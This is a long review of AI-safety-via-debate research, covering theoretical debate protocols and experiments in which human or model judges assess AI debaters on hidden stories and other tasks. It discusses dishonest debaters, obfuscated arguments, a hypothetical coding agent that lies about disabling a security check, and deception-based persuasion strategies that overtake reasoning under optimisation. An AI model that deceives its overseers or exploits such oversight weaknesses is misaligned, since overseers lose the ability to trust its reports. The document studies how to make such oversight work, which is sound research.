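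Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the rules to judgements that vary from person to person. In their example, Alice reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. When she drops a study, she must state how likely a person is to call it flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't object, the debaters settle the point by a weighted coin toss and move on. Each side supplies a random number and they add the two, so neither can rig the toss.

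This version needs another condition. If tiny errors in the probabilities can reverse the final answer, checking one step to within a small margin isn't enough. Write $M^{O}$ for the result of following the plan with human judgement $O$, and $O'$ for any slightly different judgement. The plan is *$K$-Lipschitz* if

$$\big|P[M^{O}=1]-P[M^{O'}=1]\big| < K\cdot \max_z \big|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\big|,$$

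where $z$ ranges over the questions put to people. Averaging a thousand people's answers satisfies this with a small $K$. Asking whether the number of people who said yes is odd or even doesn't, because one changed answer reverses the result. Under this condition the honest debater wins at least three times in five, which repeated debates can raise, and the number of human judgements grows with $K^2$ but not with $T$.

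The number of answers the judge needs can be large even if it doesn't grow. The published rules have the judge collect $192d^2\log 100$ answers after an objection, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. For $K=1$, that means asking about 20 million people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified the theorem, with different constants, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The result describes how the amount of oversight grows and isn't an estimate of how much would be needed in practice.

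The more serious limit is that Alice must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. In a later paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer in advance any criticism a reviewer might make. They call this a significant sacrifice. The 2018 game was attractive because nobody had to expand the whole tree of claims, but doubly-efficient debate requires this to avoid obfuscated arguments.

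### How little can the judge read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game, in which Alice writes everything and Bob points to one place, to measure how much a judge must read. It defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits (zeros or ones) that the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

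They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or points out that Alice's own final output contradicts her answer. The judge reads the name of the gate, then its output and its two inputs. Naming one of $s$ gates takes $\log_2 s$ bits, so

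$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

The judge must read about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and about 43 for one with a trillion. No rules can make this number much smaller, because a judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach only about $2^\ell$ different positions. A question that depends on all $n$ bits of its input therefore requires the judge to read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

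The main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle by reading $O(\log n)$ bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that depends only on the length of the input. So if debate can settle a question efficiently, it can do so with the judge reading very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This slightly overstates the result, because in their own formula the number of queries also rises slowly with the size of the circuit.

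But the paper's title suggests a stronger result than the theorem gives. The theorem measures the judge's work in bits, and some bits take much longer to judge than others. Checking that a gate has computed "and" correctly takes a second, whereas deciding whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw may take a day, even if the answer is a single yes or no. The debaters in this model also have unlimited computing power again, and they know exactly how the judge will decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited power, and questions that require human values, among the open problems. The result removes the worry that the judge's share of the reading might grow too large, but it does not help with the problem of obfuscated arguments.

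### Asking Bob for a probability

*Prover-estimator debate* (2025) brings back the splitting of claims that doubly-efficient debate gave up. The older rules required Bob to say which branch was false, which he can't do in an obfuscated argument. Under the new rules, he only has to estimate how likely each branch is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer knows where they are. A reviewer who had to name a bug would fail, but one allowed to give probabilities could reasonably say "I'd give each of these parts a 70% chance of working", and the programmer couldn't easily prove otherwise.

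Alice is the prover, Bob the estimator, and a person judges the last claim:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for that subclaim, until they reach a leaf claim that the judge can check.

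Alice earns points by catching Bob in an inconsistency. Let $p$ be his probability for the current claim, and let $a$ be 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. Someone neutral then draws truth values for the subclaims at random from Bob's own probabilities, and $v$ is 1 if they make the current claim true and 0 if not. With $k$ levels left to go, Alice receives

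$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{k} a\,(v-p),$$

and Bob loses the same amount. At the bottom, $v$ is the judge's verdict. Alice also receives $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ at the start if a coin weighted by Bob's first probability agrees with her answer, where $d$ is the number of levels. The number $\rho$ is a limit on how delicate an argument may be. Because of it, each round is worth $\rho$ times as much as the one before.

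In this example, the claim is that most of twelve drug studies are sound and favour the drug, and eight of them meet both conditions. There is one level of splitting, and $\rho$ is 4. Alice correctly says the claim is true and picks the study Bob has rated most inaccurately. The table shows her average score.

| What Bob does | Start | Consistency check | Judge's check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
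| Tells the truth throughout | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Denies the claim, then rates the studies truthfully | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Denies the claim and marks the studies down to match | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the last row, Bob says that two of the eight favourable studies are bad but that he doesn't know which two. He has to claim at least this much to deny the majority, and it implies that each study has a 75% chance of being sound. The judge then confirms that Alice's chosen study is sound, so Bob's estimate was off by a quarter. He avoids losing 1/16 at the start by denying the truth, but loses 1/4 later.

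Now suppose Alice is lying. Her argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the judge finds the subclaim true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten the judge finds it false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is $0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$, whereas the same argument would nearly always beat a critic under the old rules.

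The theorem extends this to any strategy Alice might use. For every Alice there is a Bob, not enormously larger than she is, whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth on average. Against him,

$$\text{Alice's average score} \le \frac{P(\text{Alice is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can make smaller by working harder. If she is always right and has a suitable argument, she can guarantee herself at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$. So an Alice who is right on 90% of questions scores noticeably less than one who is right on all of them, and training should push her towards the truth.

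The "noticeable" difference in score can be small. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, the honest score is 1/256, or about 0.0039, and the Alice who is right 90% of the time gets about 0.0035. Scores in individual debates can be hundreds of times larger than this difference, so training would need a great many debates to detect it. Bob's size also grows with $q\,2^{3q}/\eta^2$. For ten subclaims, $2^{3q}$ is about a billion, so each claim has to be split into very few subclaims.

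The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct him through a series of corrections, each of which requires the true answers, and they say explicitly that nobody could run this procedure. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists and that he is fairly small. Training would have to find him another way, and the first attempt to train language models under these rules did not go as hoped.

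### When an argument is stable

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on her having a *stable* way to split the claim. Suppose a rule $F$ combines the answers to the subclaims into a conclusion. Let $z$ be the true answers, and let $z'$ be answers drawn at random so that each one is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The errors may be related in any way. The decomposition is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

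$$P\big[F(z')\neq F(z)\big]\le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

The twelve studies meet this with $\rho=4$. Overturning the majority takes at least two errors among the eight favourable studies. If each of these eight is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the average number of errors is at most $8\varepsilon$, so the probability of two or more is at most $8\varepsilon/2 = 4\varepsilon$.

An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims is much less stable. Bob can insist that exactly one is false without saying which. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim, so $\rho$ is 10, the same as the number of subclaims. If the rules allow only $\rho=4$, he may gain more by denying the conclusion than he loses when the judge checks a subclaim, so an honest Alice is not guaranteed to win.

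Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. If Alice has only a fragile argument, she may get no credit for a true answer, but she doesn't get credit for a false one either. This is a reasonable way for a method to fail if people notice. To see whether training has worked, the researchers propose checking Alice's average score, which should fall below a known level if she can't support her answers.

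The guarantee also depends on what the debaters know. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she might raise, not only the original question, and Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, as in the 2018 game. Irving acknowledged in the discussion of the paper that the guarantee wouldn't hold against a stronger or very different Alice.

A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original 2025 version and changed the main theorem. Stability now limits the error in each subclaim's own probability, as above, whereas the 2025 rules had Bob estimate each subclaim's probability assuming that earlier ones were true or false.

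### Two thirds of the papers, or fifty of them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of questions. Alice has to commit to an answer for every subclaim, and Bob picks one subclaim at random for further debate.

Their example is an AI agent that has written a social science paper and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone accepts that the assumption is justified if a majority of the papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50, and Alice says that two thirds of them, 66, qualify. If there is in truth no majority, at most 49 qualify, and Alice has miscounted at least $66-49=17$. Bob draws one of her 66 at random. His chance of drawing a false one is at least

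$$\frac{17}{66}\approx 26\%,$$

or just over one in four. He doesn't need to have read any of the papers, or to have any idea which ones are bad.

If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers qualify, a single false one overturns the result. Checking one of the 50 at random would find it only one time in 50, and Bob would have to check them all to be certain. The rules therefore let him object that the claim is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses. Li and colleagues defend this as common sense, on the grounds that an argument made of fuzzy human judgements shouldn't persuade anybody if it fails when one of them is wrong.

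To apply this to other ways of combining evidence, they use a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. Call a set of subclaims $B$ sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in $B$ would reverse her conclusion. Give each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$ so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1, and make the total weight as small as possible. That smallest total is the sensitivity:

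$$\rho=\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive } B.$$

For Alice's 66 papers, every sensitive set includes at least 17 papers, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, and $\rho=66/17$, slightly under 4. For her 50 papers, each paper is a sensitive set by itself, so each needs a weight of 1, and $\rho=50$. This is the same number as the stability of prover-estimator debate.

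Bob also uses the weights to choose which subclaim to check. He picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, so he checks the most important evidence most often. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive set with total weight at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

The full debate repeats this for $d$ levels. At each level, Alice splits the current claim, answers every part, and loses if her answers don't support the claim or if $\rho$ is above the agreed limit. Otherwise Bob samples a part. The judge checks the leaf claim at the end. An honest Alice who has a stable decomposition and can answer everything in it always wins. If her answer is wrong, then whatever she does,

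$$P(\text{Alice loses})\ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d}}.$$

If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, for three levels, the tree has $99^3=970{,}299$ leaf claims. With $\rho=4$, one debate catches a wrong answer at least one time in $4^3=64$. Running 293 debates about the same question, each ending with one human check, catches it at least 99% of the time.

Those figures assume that neither the judge nor an honest Alice ever errs on a leaf claim. If the judge is wrong about 1% of leaf claims, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. Telling honest answers from false ones would then require comparing how often Alice loses, perhaps 1% of debates for honest answers against 2.5% for false ones, and that takes many more debates. Asking several people about each leaf claim would help if they make different mistakes.

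### Guarantees for every opponent and every question

Both sets of rules handle the same class of questions, but the newer guarantee is stronger in two respects.

Under Li and colleagues' rules, honesty is a *dominant strategy* for each debater, which means it works whatever the other one does. Alice's honest answers win however Bob plays, and Bob can use his sampling rule without knowing anything about Alice because it gives him the same chance against any strategy.

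Prover-estimator debate has only a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob chooses his best reply. The Bob who beats one dishonest Alice may do badly against another, because he only needs to choose probabilities that fool the Alice he was built for. In training, he would have to adapt as Alice changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to her, so that she never learns from games against an outdated opponent. Li and colleagues expect training towards dominant strategies to be much more stable, although they haven't tried it.

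The other improvement is a guarantee for each individual question. Prover-estimator debate has an *average-case* guarantee: at equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all of a large collection of questions correctly, but she may benefit from lying on any particular one. The newer rules have a *worst-case* guarantee, so the chance of catching a false answer is at least $1/\rho^d$ on every question. This matters if the rare exceptions are the dangerous ones, for instance if a coding agent is honest about a thousand routine changes and lies about the one that disables a security check.

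As with the 2018 game, training may never reach either kind of equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists exploration guarantees as a separate requirement, alongside good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. These guarantees would ensure that the model tries enough different behaviour during training to find the better strategies.

### Could better rules need fewer checks?

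For stable arguments, Li and colleagues proved that their rules are about as good as any can be. Suppose Bob is honest and helps the judge, and together they may ask the black box $m$ questions. If every split in Alice's tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and they want to be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, then

$$m\ge (1-2\delta)\,\rho^{d}.$$

With $\rho=4$, three levels and a 1% chance of error, they need at least 63 questions.

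A single level shows why. Alice has counted 66 papers, and a liar has hidden 17 false ones among them at random. Whichever paper the checkers ask about first, the chance that it is false is only 17 in 66. Until they find a false one, they see what they would see if Alice were honest. Nothing Alice or Bob could say changes this, because the black box's answer is the only evidence about a paper.

The bound counts both the human judgements that the judge obtains from people and those that Bob predicts for himself. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which could settle the same tree with one question to a person, but Bob would first have to examine all 970,299 leaf claims. The bound also requires all the leaf questions to be different, since asking a question once would settle every copy of it.

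Doing better would require knowing something about how human judgement works inside. If people's judgements followed a known mathematical pattern, a checker could infer many answers from a few. Li and colleagues think this implausible, since it would mean something like reading the code that produces those judgements. They also wonder, reasonably, whether Bob could be more useful. In the 2018 proposal, the critic had to know where the lie was. Here he solves a standard optimisation problem and makes random selections, which a short program could do.

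*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate requires two models of equal ability, proper incentives to compete, and one model that tells the truth. The last point is somewhat unfair, because debate is supposed to reward truth-telling, not assume it. The paper also offers an alternative that uses a single untrusted system and no opponent. It works if the computation is *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same when up to a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers change. The system commits to all the answers in advance, using cryptography in the more efficient version, and the checker asks people about only a few of them, on the order of $1/\varepsilon$.

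Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-system method can work for every computation involving a black box. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to verify every answer. Li and colleagues note that robustness in this sense implies a low sensitivity, of at most about $1/\varepsilon$. So both methods do well on questions where only widespread errors matter, and spot checks are quite effective there with or without a debate. An opponent would be most useful when one false step invalidates a long argument, but the stability condition excludes that case.

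### Which questions have stable arguments?

Questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence are the most promising. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention empirical science and legal arguments as examples. For software, they suggest that Alice supply enough overlapping tests that her code probably works even if Bob doubts any one of them.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest exception, since one bad step invalidates a proof. For a claim that needs all of its parts, $\rho$ equals $q$, so $\rho^d$ equals $q^d$ and random checks save no work compared with examining the whole tree. Many safety claims have this form too. For example, "This program has no security hole" is true only if it's true of every part of the program. The contract example that motivated doubly-efficient debate also has this form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted that companies and governments have lost millions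 over a misplaced comma.

They hope that most questions divide into these two kinds. A debate could then require a computer-checked proof in Lean for each mathematical subclaim and use probabilities for the rest. This looks workable for a paper that combines a theorem with some experiments. It helps less with a long chain of informal reasoning in which every step matters and none is mathematical.

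Independent evidence can sometimes make such a chain reliable. If each link has several separate pieces of evidence, the debaters can replace the link with a majority vote among those pieces, so that a few errors no longer break the chain. John von Neumann used the same idea to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts. But the evidence has to be independent, and the debate includes no check for this. Five studies that used the same faulty survey would count as five votes for the same mistake. When Alice relies on this method, safety as well as usefulness depends on the evidence being independent.

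The rule that combines the evidence must also be right, because the theorems assume that correct answers to the subclaims give the correct conclusion. "Most of the literature supports it" is a stable reason to believe something, but it may be a poor one in a field that rarely publishes negative results. If a judge accepts a crude rule because it is stable, the conclusion can be wrong even when every subclaim is answered correctly, and no debate will reveal the error.

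Barnes, whose trials had exposed obfuscated arguments, praised the prover-estimator proofs but didn't think they should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem is. The guarantee doesn't cover any argument in which errors can accumulate, and she doubted that the new rules would solve the examples in her original account of the problem. She acknowledged that her honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. None of the new rules provides what she wanted, a way to tell an honest but fragile argument, whose makers could quickly find a flaw if there were one, from an obfuscated argument, whose makers couldn't.

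Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work doesn't answer the empirical question of how often stable arguments exist. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving, suggested a test. Debaters would see a textbook's proof of one theorem and argue over whether it uses another theorem, before a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence that a proof is natural would look like.

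## Does debate help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

The standard experiment on debate hides a story from the judge, rather than a textbook's proof as Pfau's test would. Its questions come from QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Researchers usually pick questions that readers tend to get wrong when given 45 seconds but get right with unlimited time. They keep the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and assign one to each debater.

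In one question, the judge must decide what mainly concerns an alien ship that is carrying off a group of people. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both debaters can quote the ship's warning that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The debater defending the wrong answer infers that the masters must be bounty hunters, and the other replies that the story never mentions any. A judge who hasn't read the story can't check this reply, but can see whether the opponent finds a passage that contradicts it.

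### No gain from arguments

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers. Each writer argued for one answer to a question about a story, using one to three excerpts as support. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could open the story during that time.

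With the story alone, judges were right on 62.5% to 70.2% of questions, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the excerpts raised accuracy to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 67.7% and 71.7%. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they chose to ignore the arguments, some of them after being misled.

The writers had not replied to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. When the researchers changed the scoring so that abstaining scored better unless a judge was at least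 75% sure, judges were right 66.7% of the time without the arguments and 64.7% with them, and wrong about equally often in both cases. None of the differences was statistically significant.

### Debaters from a university team

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could see only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. Nineteen people, including twelve students from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew that those words were in the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

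Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. The difference between debate and consultancy was narrowly significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison wasn't fully controlled. Debates began in February, but the team didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, and the mix of participants changed in between.

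The team also replaced the human debaters and consultants with GPT-4 but kept human judges. Accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies, so debate had no detectable advantage. GPT-4 rarely responded to its opponent's points, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

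Accuracy leaves out how sure the judges were, and the team's scoring did not. If $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gives the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round, the score is

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t.$$

A judge who is 95% sure loses 0.07 points if right and 4.3 if wrong. A judge who says "50–50" at the start and stops scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, slightly better than that. Judges in the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so by this measure they would have done better to answer 50–50 at the start. The penalty for extra rounds explains some of this shortfall, and confident mistakes explain much of the rest.

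### More persuasive models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported a positive result with AI debaters, which the 2023 experiment had not found. Their strongest debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, using best-of-16 sampling. Debates lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit as consultancies. In the main human test, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

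| Who judged whom | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge has the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (2023) | not measured | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4 (2023) | not measured | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo judging GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

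The 60% for people without help comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. In the 2023 experiment, judges' opening estimates were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so they started with little more than a guess.

Human judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

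The finding in the paper's title concerns what happens as debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of sampling and revision, and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater rated $E_1$ should beat one rated $E_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

The best GPT-4-Turbo debater averaged 141 rating points above a plain Claude 2.1, which means winning about 69% of the time. Computing these ratings doesn't require knowing the right answers. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. More persuasive debaters were better at defending both answers, but the improvement was larger for the right one. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became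 more persuasive.

The trend also appeared with two other judge models. Human judges were also less accurate with two weaker debaters. Their accuracy was about the same with both, although model judges had rated one 139 points above the other. Evidently, people and models are persuaded by somewhat different things. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found the same upward trend, though weaker, on three tasks where the judge could not see the article. Choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not clearly help the judge.

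### Why did the results change?

Michael's team suggested three reasons why their debates had worked when those of Parrish and colleagues hadn't: lying was riskier because debaters could always face another round, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't read the story.

Later experiments give little support to the first two. Khan and colleagues found that people were exactly as accurate when they only read a finished debate as when they could take part. When debates ran for up to six rounds, model judges did best after one or two. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Extra rounds may matter more to people, since a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in the 2023 human debates came from judges who stopped after one round.

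Debater skill probably explains part of the difference between GPT-4's results in 2023 and 2024, but a better model may not have been necessary. In their first trial with people, Khan and colleagues used the same long-context version of GPT-4 as Michael's team, without best-of-N sampling, and debate already beat consultancy. They gave the debaters different instructions, and Michael's team had acknowledged that its own instructions might not have shown what GPT-4 could do. Skill is a less convincing explanation for the 2022 results, because the researchers graded a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments from the two-turn study and the average was above 7 out of 10.

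Access to the story seems much more important. A judge who can get about two thirds of the questions right by skimming has less to gain than one who is guessing. The studies also used different baselines. The 2022 studies gave the same quotations to the judges who saw no arguments, so they tested whether arguments help beyond the evidence quoted in them. The later studies compared judges who saw a debate with judges who saw no evidence, or evidence from only one side. By that standard, the one-turn study also had a small positive result, because judges with excerpts and arguments did 1 to 5 points better than judges with only the story.

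### Is it the debate or the quotations?

Judges who haven't read the story learn something true about it from each verified quotation. They could therefore improve just by learning more of the story, even if neither debater ever refuted the other.

Khan and colleagues tested this by showing a GPT-4-Turbo judge only the arguments or only the quotations from debates. The judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with both, because a liar could make things up. Seeing only quotations made it much more accurate than seeing both, so the arguments helped the liar. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read.

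Human judges also seem to rely on quotations. Of 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly used the quotations to decide. When people misjudged a debate, the most common cause was that the honest side had chosen its quotations badly, which happened in 67% of cases. The 2022 studies also suggest that judges rely on quotations, and in the detective-story debates of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who cited physical evidence tended to be more accurate.

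This is a serious objection to reading the results as support for the 2018 proposal, in which the judge learns from seeing one debater expose the flaw in the other's reasoning, but the opponent is still useful. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with debate, so the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation. A lying consultant chooses what to reveal and can leave out the key passage, which an opponent who has read the story has every reason to quote. The judge never got that passage out of the consultant in 52% of the mistaken consultancies in the 2023 experiment and 74% of those in the 2024 study.

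These experiments show most clearly that two rival advocates bring out evidence that one alone would keep hidden. It is less clear that the advocates need to answer each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained debaters on the same kind of stories, a judge who read two opposing consultants with no rebuttals came within 4 percentage points of the accuracy achieved with debate.

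A simpler way to deal with missing evidence is to give it to the judge. All four judge models that Kenton and colleagues tested did best when they could read the article, including Gemma 7B, a small Google model that the debates did not help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which tested AI judges without debate, found that one judge wrongly flagged 80% of sound material without the source article and 31% with it.

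Debate would be useful where there is too much evidence to read, such as the literature behind a research report. Khan and colleagues consider it an open question whether their method would work in such cases. Finding the decisive passage in one short story is much easier than finding it in several thousand papers.

### A judge who believes almost everyone

Beating consultancy may also say more about the judge than about debate. According to Michael, the AI judge in the 2024 study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Half the consultants were defending the wrong answer, so this limits how accurate the judge could be. Let $t$ be the share of right consultants that the judge believes, $w$ the share of wrong ones, and $b=\tfrac12(t+w)$ the share it believes overall. Then

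$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\big(t+1-w\big)=t+\tfrac12-b\;\le\;1.5-b.$$

If the judge believes 90% of consultants ($b=0.9$), accuracy can't exceed 60%. The reported 54% would mean that the judge believed about 94% of the consultants arguing for the right answer and 86% of those arguing for the wrong one. Debate has no such limit, because a judge inclined to believe everyone still has to pick one of two debaters.

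The same arithmetic partly explains why accuracy falls as consultants become more persuasive, since a judge's accuracy must approach 50% as the judge agrees with them more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight, notes that consultancy can induce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

For this reason, the 22-point lead over consultancy with AI judges is weak evidence. The 10-point lead with human judges is better evidence, since they were much harder to fool, and it was the same size in 2023 and 2024. Comparing debate with no help avoids the problem. Both kinds of judge scored 28 points higher with debate, though this gain includes whatever they learned from the quotations. Michael also reports that stronger debaters were still linked to more accurate verdicts in the later training study, which used a judge with better-calibrated confidence.

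Kenton and colleagues added an open version of consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. The consultant chose the right answer on 88% of the hidden-article questions, and judges were more accurate with it than with a debate. But when the stronger model chose the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in a debate. Which method looks better depends on how often the model is wrong, and the usual experiment sets that rate at 50%.

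Debate can also look more effective than it is when the debaters are bad at lying. Chatbots trained to be honest sometimes concede when told to defend a falsehood. If they always did, the judge would be right every time, but this wouldn't show that debate works. Khan and colleagues chose these stories partly because a long text nearly always contains a passage that a debater can quote for the wrong answer, which made concessions rare. They still consider it unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

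### Has the result held with newer models?

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) reports debates between Qwen 2.5 models about stories hidden from the judge, which was another model. The experiment started with 35 one-line strategies, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" and "You invent data". Over 20 generations, the researchers kept the winning strategies and had a model write variations on them. A strategy's win rate again correlated with the accuracy of the judge's verdicts (0.89 in one test).

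That test used the smallest model and ten questions. It also covered every family of strategies, and including the one that Reedi and colleagues deliberately kept bad as a control probably makes the correlation look stronger. In another run, with 100 questions, strategies based on deception overtook those based on reasoning in the last two generations. If that advantage kept growing, the trend could reverse with further optimisation. The study had no human judges and used Qwen 2.5 models, which date from 2024, so it doesn't show whether people would still reach 88% with the far more capable models of late 2026 defending the wrong answers.

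Other recent studies have changed the task. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters argue about factual claims and cite reference sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 debates without any privileged information.

Anyone repeating the story test with a current model as judge would first have to check that the model doesn't already know the story. The texts are in the public domain and free online, and Michael's team thought GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without help, so it apparently couldn't use whatever it remembered, but a newer model might be able to.

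## Does debate help a judge who sees the evidence but is less capable?

A judge who can read a whole maths problem doesn't need debaters to quote it, so debate can help only by making mistakes easier to spot. This is closer to what Irving and colleagues had in mind in 2018. The results have been much less consistent than in experiments where the judge has to answer questions about a hidden story.

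### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton and colleagues ran an early test on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those six covered school maths, logic puzzles, common misconceptions, exam questions from many subjects, graduate-level science and questions about images. Copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before judges that were equally strong or weaker.

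When the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy is a weaker baseline than direct answering, where the judge decides alone. On text tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. With four judges tested, one gain at that level of significance could easily be due to chance.

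When the stronger model could choose which side to argue, judges who could see all the evidence were about as accurate with debate as with consultancy. They rejected more of the model's wrong choices in debate, but also more of its right ones, as judges did when the articles were hidden from them.

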